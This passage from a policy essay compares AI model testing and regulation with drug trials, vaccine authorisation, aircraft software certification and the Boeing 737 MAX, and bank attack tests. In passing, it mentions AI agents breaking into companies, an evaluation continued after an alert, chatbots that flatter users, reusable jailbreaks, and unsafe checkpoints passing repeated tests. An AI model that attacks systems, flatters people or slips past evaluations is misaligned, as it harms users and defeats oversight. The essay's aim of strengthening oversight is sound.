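GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 came out during the year without enforcement, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a month after that year ended. If OpenAI offers Astra in the EU, its Model Report should describe the resources Apollo had in its three days with the model and whether Apollo's findings influenced the decision. The Commission can then ask OpenAI why three days were enough.

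The Commission can also test models itself. The Act gives it access through ordinary connections and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a draft act setting out the details would also cover the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that run the model, and every kind of access the developer gives its own employees. The institute supports the draft because some risks don't show up in a model's answers, and because clear terms would prevent long legal disputes.

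Such access would be deeper than most outside evaluators have had, and the Commission wouldn't depend on a developer's goodwill to get it again. But a regulator that starts after release can't prevent harm in the first weeks. It would also need people who know how to use the access, and there are too few of them.

### American rules

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes a similar approach. Neither law sets a minimum testing period, so a developer that gave outside evaluators only three days could comply with California's law by reporting that accurately.

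In the United States, CAISI tests models for the federal government under voluntary agreements with developers. It had one week with each of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, about a quarter of the 20 business days the European code gives as an example. NIST (2026), the agency that houses CAISI, published a draft framework for evaluating AI in August and took comments on it until 6 October. The United States, the EU and the UK all belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which issued guidance for third-party evaluators in July.

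American developers that sell in Europe may apply the European figure at home too, since they usually test a model once for all markets. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, so if the AI Office treated 20 business days as a real minimum, their American users would also benefit.

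## Drug and vaccine trials

The European code suggests how many days testing should take, but not how many people should do it. Drug regulators give figures for both how many people should take a new medicine before it goes on sale and how long the company should follow them. They need both because some side effects are too rare to appear in a small trial and others develop too slowly to appear in a short one.

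In the United States, the company developing a drug or vaccine pays for the trials and usually runs them. But it can't start testing on people if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects, and it can't sell the product until the FDA approves it.

### From twenty people to thousands

After laboratory and animal tests, a company sends the FDA its results and a plan for the first human trial. It may begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects. The trials then grow in phases:

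| Phase | Typical number of people | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? |
| 2 | up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and what are its common side effects? |
| 3 | hundreds to thousands, or tens of thousands for some vaccines | Does it work better than a placebo or an existing treatment, and is it safe enough? |
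| 4 | people who take it after approval | Does it have rarer or slower harms? |

After each phase, the company decides whether to continue, and the FDA can halt a trial at any point. The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs move from phase 1 to phase 2, and about a third of those move on to phase 3. Roughly three in four drugs therefore drop out before the company gives them to thousands of people.

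Before phase 3, the company writes a protocol that sets who can take part, what dose they get, how long the trial lasts and the primary endpoint, which is the outcome that will decide whether the drug worked. If the company could choose the endpoint after seeing the results, it could pick whichever outcome looked best. A useless drug measured on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false success, will appear to succeed on at least one 64% of the time.

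In most large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. An independent board of doctors and statisticians does know, and checks the results at planned points. It can recommend stopping because the drug is hurting people, because it works so well that withholding it would be unfair, or because the trial has no realistic chance of success. The company formally makes the final decision, but would struggle to defend ignoring the board.

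Checking the results repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. By the usual standard, a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work if the board looks once, and a 14% chance if it looks five times and stops at the first success. Statisticians correct for this by agreeing on a stricter standard before the trial starts. For five looks, the total risk of a false positive returns to 5% if each look requires a result that chance alone would produce only about 1.6% of the time.

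### What 1,500 patients can rule out

Regulators and drug companies from Europe, the US and Japan agreed on a common standard for medicines that treat non-life-threatening conditions and are taken for more than six months. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) sets out the numbers. The last column below gives the zero-failure bound for a harm that none of the patients suffered.

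| Patients | Time on the drug | Highest rate still compatible with no cases (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| about 1,500 in total | any length | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |
| 300 to 600 | six months | 1% to 0.5% |
| 100 | one year | 3% |

The guideline calls for the largest long-term group at six months because most side effects first appear, and are most frequent, in the first few months of treatment. It also calls for 100 people to be treated for a year because some serious harms may start later. The figure of 100 is, according to the guideline, largely a judgement about what is practical.

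Three per cent is a high limit for a serious harm. A drug that seriously hurt 2% of its users each year would hurt no one in a year-long trial of 100 people about 13% of the time. Once in use, it would each year seriously hurt 20,000 of every million people who took it. Under the guideline, trials aren't expected to measure harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. Regulators accept this because much larger trials would keep useful drugs from patients for longer.

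They also allow exceptions. A company needs more patients or more time if animal studies or related drugs suggest a late harm, or if the drug offers only a small benefit. It may need fewer patients if few people have the disease. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients because it required companies to monitor the drug after it went on sale. These adjustments are more useful than the numbers because they tie the amount of testing to a specific concern.

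### Two months for the Covid-19 vaccines

The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (October 2020) recommended that companies follow trial participants for a median of at least two months after the last dose before the agency authorised a vaccine for emergency use. This meant that at least half the participants would have been followed for that long.

In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, Krause and Gruber (2020), two senior officials in the FDA's vaccine office, explained the choice of two months. Harms that a vaccine might plausibly cause generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves time to notice and investigate them. A shorter trial might also have measured only the protection from early antibodies, which peak within two to four weeks and could soon fade.

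Two months of safety follow-up was a compromise. The FDA generally wants at least six months for an ordinary licence, and shingles vaccine trials followed people for a median of 1.3 to 3.9 years. Krause and Gruber accepted that the new technology in some Covid-19 vaccines was a reason to wait longer, but they thought the long record of earlier vaccines, the urgency of the pandemic and the high effectiveness the FDA would demand justified the shorter period.

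The FDA set other conditions in advance. A vaccine had to prevent at least half of the cases in its trial, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. The company had to follow well over 3,000 vaccinated people for at least a month. The FDA also wanted enough severe Covid-19 cases in the trial, generally five or more in the placebo group, to check that the vaccine wasn't making the disease worse.

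The presidential election was four weeks away, and CBS News' *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election* reported that the two-month rule had probably ended any chance of authorisation before the vote. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* says the White House had reportedly blocked stricter guidance, which the FDA then issued hours after disclosing some of the same advice in papers for a public meeting. Slides from FDA (2020) show that some of its outside advisers thought two months was too short. The guidance wasn't legally binding, but once the FDA had published the two-month period and the reasons for it, nobody could shorten it quietly.

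Pfizer began its phase 3 trial in late July with a plan for 30,000 participants and expanded it to 44,000 in September, according to Roll Call. About 22,000 of them got the vaccine. If none of those 22,000 suffered a particular harm, the rate of that harm was probably below one in 7,300. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December, about four and a half months after the trial began.

Several rarer harms emerged only in mass use. Severe allergic reactions appeared on the first day of Britain's vaccination programme in December 2020, but doctors recognised the blood clots and heart inflammation only after millions of people had been vaccinated. The table gives approximate US rates and the number of cases expected in a trial with 22,000 vaccinated people.

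| Harm | Approximate rate | Expected cases among 22,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Severe allergic reaction (Pfizer and Moderna) | 5 per million doses | 0.2 |
| Blood clots with low platelets (Johnson & Johnson) | 4 per million doses | 0.1 |
| Heart inflammation in males aged 16–17 (second Pfizer dose) | 100 per million doses | 2, if all 22,000 had been in this group |

One person in Johnson & Johnson's trial had a rare type of blood clot after vaccination. The company paused the trial to investigate, but nobody could tell from one case whether the vaccine was responsible. In April 2021 US officials paused use of the vaccine after finding six such cases among nearly 7 million doses.

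The clots usually appeared within about two weeks, so following the same participants for another year would have helped little. The company would have had to vaccinate about 750,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

### Rofecoxib and a harm that looked ordinary

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA approved it in May 1999. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials by then, more than three times the total in the guideline, and the results had shown no increase in heart attacks or strokes.

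In 2000 Merck published a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Of those on rofecoxib, 0.4% had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, but the trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether this was true. The ICH guideline warns that comparing two active drugs doesn't show how often patients would have had the same problem without either. The FDA added the finding to rofecoxib's label in 2002, and Merck kept selling the drug.

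A Merck trial testing whether rofecoxib stopped growths in the colon from coming back showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 2,600 people were to take either the drug or a placebo for three years. In the published count, 46 people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 on placebo. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than 1 in 100 trials. The outside safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. A team led by FDA scientist David Graham later estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

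A trial that only met the guideline's minimum would have had almost no chance of detecting this. Among 600 people treated for six months, about two would have had such an event on placebo and four or five on rofecoxib. People of this age have heart attacks even without the drug, so only a comparison with similar untreated people could reveal the extra ones.

A simple formula shows when a trial needs more people and when it needs more time. Suppose N people take a drug, the trial follows each of them for T years, and the drug causes harm at an extra rate of r per person per year, starting after a delay of L years. The expected number of extra cases is roughly

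N · r · (T − L)

as long as T is greater than L. If T is less than L, the expected number is zero, however many people take part. With the vaccine clots, L was a matter of days but the risk was tiny, so the trial needed a larger N. With a harm that starts late, only a longer T will do.

It is not clear whether rofecoxib raised risk from the first day or only after a delay. According to the first published report, the extra risk appeared only after 18 months, but the journal removed that claim in 2006 because the statistical test didn't support it. If the risk began on the first day, following 18,000 people for two months would have been about as informative as following 1,000 for three years, but if it began after 18 months, no two-month trial of any size could have found it. A regulator who doesn't know the delay can't safely make up for a shorter trial with more participants, which is a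 good reason to set minimums for both length and size.

### The file, the clock and what follows approval

A company seeking approval sends the FDA its trial results, usually including data on individual patients, along with its animal studies, manufacturing details and proposed label. FDA staff can reanalyse the data and inspect the trial sites. After an initial 60-day check of the file, the agency aims to decide on a new substance within ten months, or six for a priority drug. If the agency misses the target, the drug stays off the market. Under the European AI code, by contrast, a developer can release its model without waiting for a reply to its report.

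The FDA moved much faster for the Covid-19 vaccines, deciding on Pfizer's request in three weeks. It still held a public meeting of outside experts to discuss the request, and promised to publish the briefing papers at least two business days before the meeting. Outsiders could therefore read the evidence before the decision, which they can't do when a system card is published on the day the model is released.

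After approval, the company must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning about them. Since 2007, partly because of rofecoxib, the FDA has been able to order new studies and label changes. Reports from doctors and patients work well for detecting unusual side effects, such as clots combined with low platelets, but badly for detecting those that are common even without the drug, since a doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack has no particular reason to suspect a painkiller.

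Wide release can also weaken the best source of evidence. Krause and Gruber wanted the vaccine trials to keep their placebo groups for as long as feasible so that researchers could detect later harms and fading protection. But once the FDA authorised the vaccines, companies began offering vaccination to placebo recipients, which shrank the comparison groups.

### What AI developers could copy

AI developers could adopt the practice of asking permission before the first risky exposure. For a drug, that exposure is the first injection or pill. For an AI agent, it may come during training or an internal test, as it did for Hugging Face. A developer could run a few closely watched agents first and decide in advance what results it must see before running 20,000. The vaccine rules also required companies to give recipients a fact sheet with an option to refuse, which Hugging Face was not offered.

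Developers could also state before testing which results would block a release. OpenAI weighed good user ratings against its testers' unease about GPT-4o after seeing both, when a launch was close. Fixing the endpoint in advance also guards against retesting until a model passes. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a noisy test. If the developer tests ten successive checkpoints, all equally unsafe, and accepts the first pass, one will get through 65% of the time. A developer that retrains and retests should therefore report every attempt and confirm the last result with a new test.

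An independent board would have been useful at OpenAI in June 2026, when on-call staff let an evaluation continue after an alert. But drug trial boards usually meet weeks or months apart, which is far too slow for agents that can break into a company within days. An AI version would need automatic stops, with outsiders deciding whether the work can resume.

Follow-up after release would also work for AI models if someone keeps a comparison group. A developer could leave a random sample of willing users on the old model for several months and compare their wellbeing with that of the other willing users. Incident reports alone would probably reveal an agent attacking a company but not a small rise in loneliness, for the same reason that doctors' reports did not reveal the heart attacks.

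### Where the comparison breaks down

The FDA approves a drug for a stated condition, dose and group of patients. Doctors can prescribe it for other uses, but its trials tested a specific one. People use the same language model to write poems, debug software and ask about chest pain, and nobody can run the equivalent of a phase 3 trial for every use.

A drug also stays the same after approval, and its maker needs the FDA's consent for major manufacturing changes, whereas AI models, the software around them and the way people use them change constantly. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions no longer apply. That seems to suit AI better than a one-off approval.

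Trial participants usually resemble future patients closely enough for the results to apply to them, although trials often exclude very old or very sick people. Test prompts are a less representative sample of real use, and AI models also face attackers who search for a jailbreak and reuse it, a problem vaccines don't have. ICH E1's arithmetic can therefore help assess accidental harms from AI, if the test prompts resemble real ones, but not deliberate misuse.

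AI models are easier to test and withdraw than drugs and vaccines in some respects. A developer can run a model on a million prompts overnight without endangering anyone, as long as the sandbox contains it. It can also withdraw a faulty model within a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, while nobody can remove a vaccine from people who have received it. But a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

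### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

Geoffrey Hinton wants an approval system for AI like the FDA's, according to *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026). *"FDA" for artificial intelligence* (Sky News Arabia) reports his argument that a company must convince the FDA that a new drug is safe, at a cost of about a billion dollars, and that AI needs at least that much scrutiny. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) cites drug trials as evidence that other dangerous industries don't rely on companies to evaluate their own risks. That is only partly right, because drug companies run their own trials, though the FDA can set conditions, check the data and refuse approval.

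*Certified Safe* (2024) argues more cautiously that governments should seriously consider requiring approval for the most capable models, but should make several preparations first. The shortage of qualified evaluators is a reason to prepare first, since an agency that can't judge the evidence will either approve everything or block everything.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved closer to the idea when he proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, reports that they include risk assessments before training, and government-approved testing and audits that could block a model's deployment. Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a more capable one. That is about as long as the vaccine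 follow-up, but Gupta quotes him justifying the wait as a way to limit the speed of automated AI development, not as time for harms to appear.

Critics attack such proposals from both sides. Alan Al-Qareh, an AI analyst, told Sky News Arabia that a drug takes ten years to reach patients while a model is out of date in six months. He expects the cost of approval to ruin start-ups and leave the market to a few rich companies, and would rather make developers buy insurance and pay for the harm they cause. The concern about start-ups is reasonable, though a law could exempt smaller models. The ten years are less of an obstacle than they sound, since they cover a drug's entire development. The FDA authorised a Covid-19 vaccine within five months of the start of its phase 3 trial. Insurance would give developers a reason to be careful, but no insurer could cover the worst harms that people fear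 from AI.

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers applying existing laws to particular uses of AI, and asks who would set the criteria for a safe model. Setting them would be very difficult. The FDA can ask whether a vaccine prevents half of cases, but no comparable endpoint exists for a general-purpose model. By contrast, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some safety experts think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

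The Trump administration considered the comparison with the FDA but rejected its substance. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) recounts how Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, likened a planned order on AI to the FDA's work three weeks before Trump cancelled the signing. The draft order was voluntary and would have let the National Security Agency run classified tests. Görgen argues that the FDA's legitimacy depends on being unable to drop its rules when they inconvenience companies. The FDA's dispute with the White House in 2020 suggests that this independence is less secure than he implies, although the two-month rule did survive.

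Trump signed a revised order in June. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the earlier draft. It also reports that the order rules out using the scheme to create mandatory licensing. Thirty calendar days is close to the European code's 20 business days. In July Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, said the administration would not require formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

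Some in the AI industry prefer a body like FINRA, which the financial industry funds to regulate its own brokers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed such a body and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea. The paper calls on Congress to create a new expert agency that would require safety testing. A FINRA-style body could probably hire experts and update its tests faster than a government agency, but developers might have too much influence over results that would block their own products.

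Congress may take up the question in 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects a change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though the White House may still resist. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

The FDA is working out how to handle language models inside medical devices. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) describes an FDA discussion paper's proposal to let a model's developer voluntarily give the agency confidential information, which the agency could consult when reviewing devices built on that model. This avoids the problem that a language model has no defined use, because the FDA would be judging a particular device for particular patients. The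 proposal would not cover people who ask the same model for medical advice at home.

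## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Drug regulators accept that trials will miss harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. For large airliners, aviation regulators require that any failure that would probably destroy the aircraft and kill people on board happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. This target is so strict that no test can show whether an aircraft meets it.

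Regulators worked this number out from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures this serious, so each can happen only once in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that even at this rate, a failure would have about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

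The zero-failure bound requires about 3 billion flight hours without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure happens at most once per billion hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need over 340,000 years, and 1,000 aircraft would need over 340 years.

### Why nobody can test software to this standard

For hardware that wears out, engineers can get around the problem by calculation. If a part fails once in 100,000 hours, they can measure that rate in a laboratory. Two such parts that fail independently will both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Software instead fails because somebody made a mistake in writing or specifying it, and a second copy contains the same mistake.

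In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered the possible solutions. The simplest is to test many copies at once. For a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, the average wait for a failure is 1.1 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000.

Testers could instead fix faults as they find them and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli calculated that reaching the target in one experimental program would require removing 23 faults, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the most frequent faults first, so each further improvement takes more testing. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, almost 12 times as much testing raised the average running time between failures by a factor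 of less than four.

A third idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program, run all three, and use the majority's output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Showing that shared failures are rare enough would take as much testing as showing that a single program is reliable enough.

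Littlewood and Strigini put the limit in its simplest form. If an observer with no prior opinion sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. To be much more confident, the observer needs strong evidence from another source. A good record with the same development method is weaker evidence than it seems. If the method has produced ten successes in ten projects, the same kind of reasoning gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding next time, which is far too low for a flight control system.

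The argument has held up well. Littlewood and Strigini returned to it in 2011 in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledging that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. With such tests, the main doubt is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also denied ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

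### Severity sets the depth

Because regulators can't measure whether software meets the target, they look at how the manufacturer built and checked it. Engineers first list the ways each function could fail and rate the worst effect of each failure. The rating determines how rare the failure must be and how thoroughly they must check the software that could cause it.

The main standard for software is DO-178C, published in 2011. It has five levels and sets objectives, which are tasks the developer must show it has done, such as checking that the code meets the requirements.

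| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Of which need independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: probable loss of the aircraft, with deaths | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, a few people badly hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major: significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
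| Minor: slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |
| None | no limit | E | 0 | 0 |

Independence means that someone other than the author checks the work, though that person may be a colleague. Moving from level B to level A, which covers the most severe failures, mostly adds independent checking. The number of objectives barely rises, but the number that require independence rises from 18 to 30.

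The tests also become more demanding. At level C, they must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also take every branch, and at level A they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but as few as 11 well-chosen tests can meet the level A rule.

The developer keeps its plans, requirements, code, test results and problem reports. At the higher levels, a reviewer can trace any requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace any piece of code back to the reason it exists.

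None of this shows that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, and DO-178C doesn't claim so. Littlewood and Strigini criticized an earlier version of the standard, complaining that regulators demand a very low failure rate and then, because nobody can prove it, accept "some other, insufficient method of certification". In 2011 they added that nobody was collecting good evidence of how well the recommended practices work. Still, the overall safety record is excellent. The five-year average published in 2019 was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. Nobody can say how much of this is due to the software rules, but the industry's long safety record gives it some justification for continuing its current practices.

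### How MCAS got through

This system can fail when the severity rating is wrong, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing applied for certification in June 2012, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted it in March 2017. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

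Both accidents involved MCAS, software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2021) listed this reliance as the first safety issue and MCAS's repeated commands as the second.

The most detailed technical account of the certification is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. It reports that the safety assessment classed an MCAS malfunction as hazardous, one step below catastrophic, which meant it could happen no more than once in 10 million flight hours. To meet this limit, the assessment assumed a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres.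 MCAS itself could therefore malfunction once in 10,000 hours. The panel objected that engineers normally use the one in 1,000 figure to choose flight tests. For ordinary flight, Boeing gave the malfunction a lower rating, major.

These ratings depended on pilots reacting quickly. Boeing assumed that a crew would take one second to recognise the problem and three to respond. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, so in those four seconds the stabilizer would move only about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot could easily correct. If the crew took longer, MCAS could move it 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds and then start again.

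The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the official guidance on pilots' reaction times, part of which dates to the 1960s. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even when the pilots expected something to go wrong. The guidance was written for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The crews of both aircraft faced several alarms at once, and the crew in Indonesia had no reason to expect MCAS because Boeing had left it out of the manual.

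MCAS had also changed during development. Boeing first designed it for steep turns at high speed, but test flights showed that the MAX handled unacceptably as it approached a stall. Boeing therefore extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer about four times as far. The certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment never described the extension to low speeds. The panel says that the FAA received the hazard summary too late to influence the design, and that descriptions of MCAS were spread across several documents.

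The rules for updating an existing aircraft made this worse. Boeing had to assess only what it changed and whatever those changes affected. The sensor came unchanged from the previous 737 and MCAS didn't affect it, so the rules didn't require Boeing to assess how the sensor affected MCAS.

### Boeing checking Boeing

US law lets the FAA delegate much of its work to a manufacturer's staff. The FAA first let Boeing's certification unit approve about 40% of the plans for showing that the MAX met the rules, and later handed over more, including safety documents on MCAS. The unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, and was responsible for all of Boeing's airliners.

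The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepts delegation in principle, since most countries use it and a regulator can't employ an expert on everything. But it objects that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work, and it believes that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees who acted for the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reached a harsher verdict in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), blaming faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

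The FAA also kept the MAX flying after the first crash. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the fault wasn't fixed. The agency had told pilots how to respond to the fault and expected a software fix within months, but the second crash happened before the fix was ready.

### Twenty months on the ground

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and let it fly again on 18 November 2020. It refused to promise Boeing a date, and it took back work that it would normally have delegated. The main changes were:

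| Problem | What the FAA required |
|---|---|
| MCAS acted on one sensor | It compares two sensors and switches off if they disagree |
| It could activate again and again | It activates only once for each event |
| It could overpower the pilots | Pilots can always counter it with the control column |
| One flight computer could move the stabilizer by mistake | The two flight computers check each other |
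| Boeing had left it out of the manual | Manuals describe it, and pilots train for it in a simulator |

Airlines also had to test the sensors on every grounded aircraft and fly it once without passengers. European and Canadian regulators did their own reviews and approved the aircraft in January 2021. Most of the 20 months therefore went to redesign and review. The period was far too short to show statistically that the new version was safe, and nobody claimed that it did.

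### Would more test flights have helped?

Insurance Journal (2019) reported that US accident investigators called for better flight testing of systems like MCAS. Simply adding more flights of the same kind would probably have found nothing. If the sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours, for example, another 3,000 hours of test flights would miss the problem 97% of the time.

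A tester could have found the problem in an afternoon by feeding MCAS a false reading, ideally in a simulator with ordinary airline pilots who had not been warned. Boeing never designed a test of how crews would cope with MCAS because nobody had marked the system as needing one. When Boeing tested how the aircraft handled with the stabilizer out of position, it assumed the stabilizer moved at 0.2 degrees a second. At MCAS's actual rate, the stabilizer would have moved a third further in the same time.

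Testing alone wouldn't have been enough. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing kept assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds. More test flights wouldn't have corrected the outdated documents or given the FAA more engineers. Test flights also contributed to the danger, because they revealed the stalling problem that led Boeing to make MCAS more powerful. That change received less scrutiny than the original design, though it needed as much.

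### When nobody can read the code

AI developers can't copy most of DO-178C. A reviewer can trace a line of flight software to the requirement behind it, but nobody can do that for any of the billions of numerical weights a language model learns in training. Developers could easily run tests that exercise every weight, but would learn almost nothing from them about how the model behaves.

The standard would work much better for the ordinary software around a model, such as the sandbox, the permissions and the switch that stops an agent. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the whole system so that no complex program has to be ultra-reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for example, assumed that safety software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, and relied on separate safety mechanisms for any further protection. Johnson and Butler similarly argue in *Design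 for Validation* that engineers can verify a system mathematically only if they design it for that from the start. An AI agent would therefore need a barrier simple enough for someone to check in full. Such a barrier is a good way to keep agents off the internet, but it can't help with a chatbot that flatters people, because the harm is in the words the chatbot is supposed to produce.

AI testing can also follow aircraft certification in matching the depth of checking to the severity of harm. But the same model may write advertisements and run a company's servers, and its worst possible use will nearly always be catastrophic. Rating each use by what the model can reach and who would stop it would be more informative than rating the model. Someone outside the team should set each rating and revise it whenever the model gets new tools or permissions. The European code's exemption for models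 "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one should be applied with the same care, because a small change can make an old weakness dangerous, as MCAS did with a sensor that Boeing hadn't changed.

Developers also make assumptions about how people will react. OpenAI expects staff to pause work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It could test whether they do by staging alerts without warning, at night as well as during the day. A safety case that relies on people stepping in should include the results of such tests.

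Delegation is a harder problem, because few outsiders could take over the checking that AI companies do themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, disclosure of auditors' financial ties, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These rules would make it harder for a company to pressure its auditors, but they wouldn't have solved the FAA's problem, which was that 24 engineers couldn't keep up with 1,500 people at Boeing.

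Airliners also change slowly and stay in service for decades, so each new design can rely on parts with millions of hours of use. AI developers mostly lack this advantage. Littlewood and Strigini think that small improvements, each left in operation long enough to build up a record, can lead to very high reliability, though they trust this approach less for software. OpenAI, by contrast, had planned to release a successor to GPT-6 Astra only a month after it.

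## Attack tests that European banks must undergo

European law requires the largest banks to let skilled testers attack them for at least 12 weeks. This is the closest regulated equivalent of red teaming an AI model, since drug trials and aircraft tests mainly look for accidents. But the testers attack systems the bank is already using, while it stays open, and the test isn't a condition for putting anything on the market.

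The requirement comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), which has applied since January 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the binding details. Banks can use the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) from the European Central Bank (ECB) as a handbook. The ECB published the framework's first version in 2018, so European authorities had years of experience with such tests before the law made them compulsory.

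### Who has to take part

DORA calls these exercises "threat-led penetration tests". They imitate a complete attack on the organization, including its staff and procedures, by the kind of people likely to attempt one. An ordinary penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in a single system.

Banks that regulators class as systemically important must undergo these tests. The tests are also mandatory for clearing houses, securities depositories, payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the past two years, and the biggest exchanges and insurers. The responsible authority can exempt a firm if its risks don't justify a test, and can add firms outside these categories.

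Article 26 of DORA, reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, requires a test at least every three years, though the authority can ask for tests more or less often. The ECB doesn't expect them much more often than every three years because they are expensive and take up staff time.

### One test from start to finish

| Stage | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | up to 6 months | The bank chooses what to test and hires the testers |
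| Threat intelligence | about 4 to 6 weeks | An outside company studies who might attack the bank, and how |
| Attack plan | 2 to 3 weeks | The testers turn at least three scenarios into a plan |
| Active attack | at least 12 weeks | The testers try to reach agreed targets |
| Reports and replay | up to 10 weeks | Attackers and defenders compare records |
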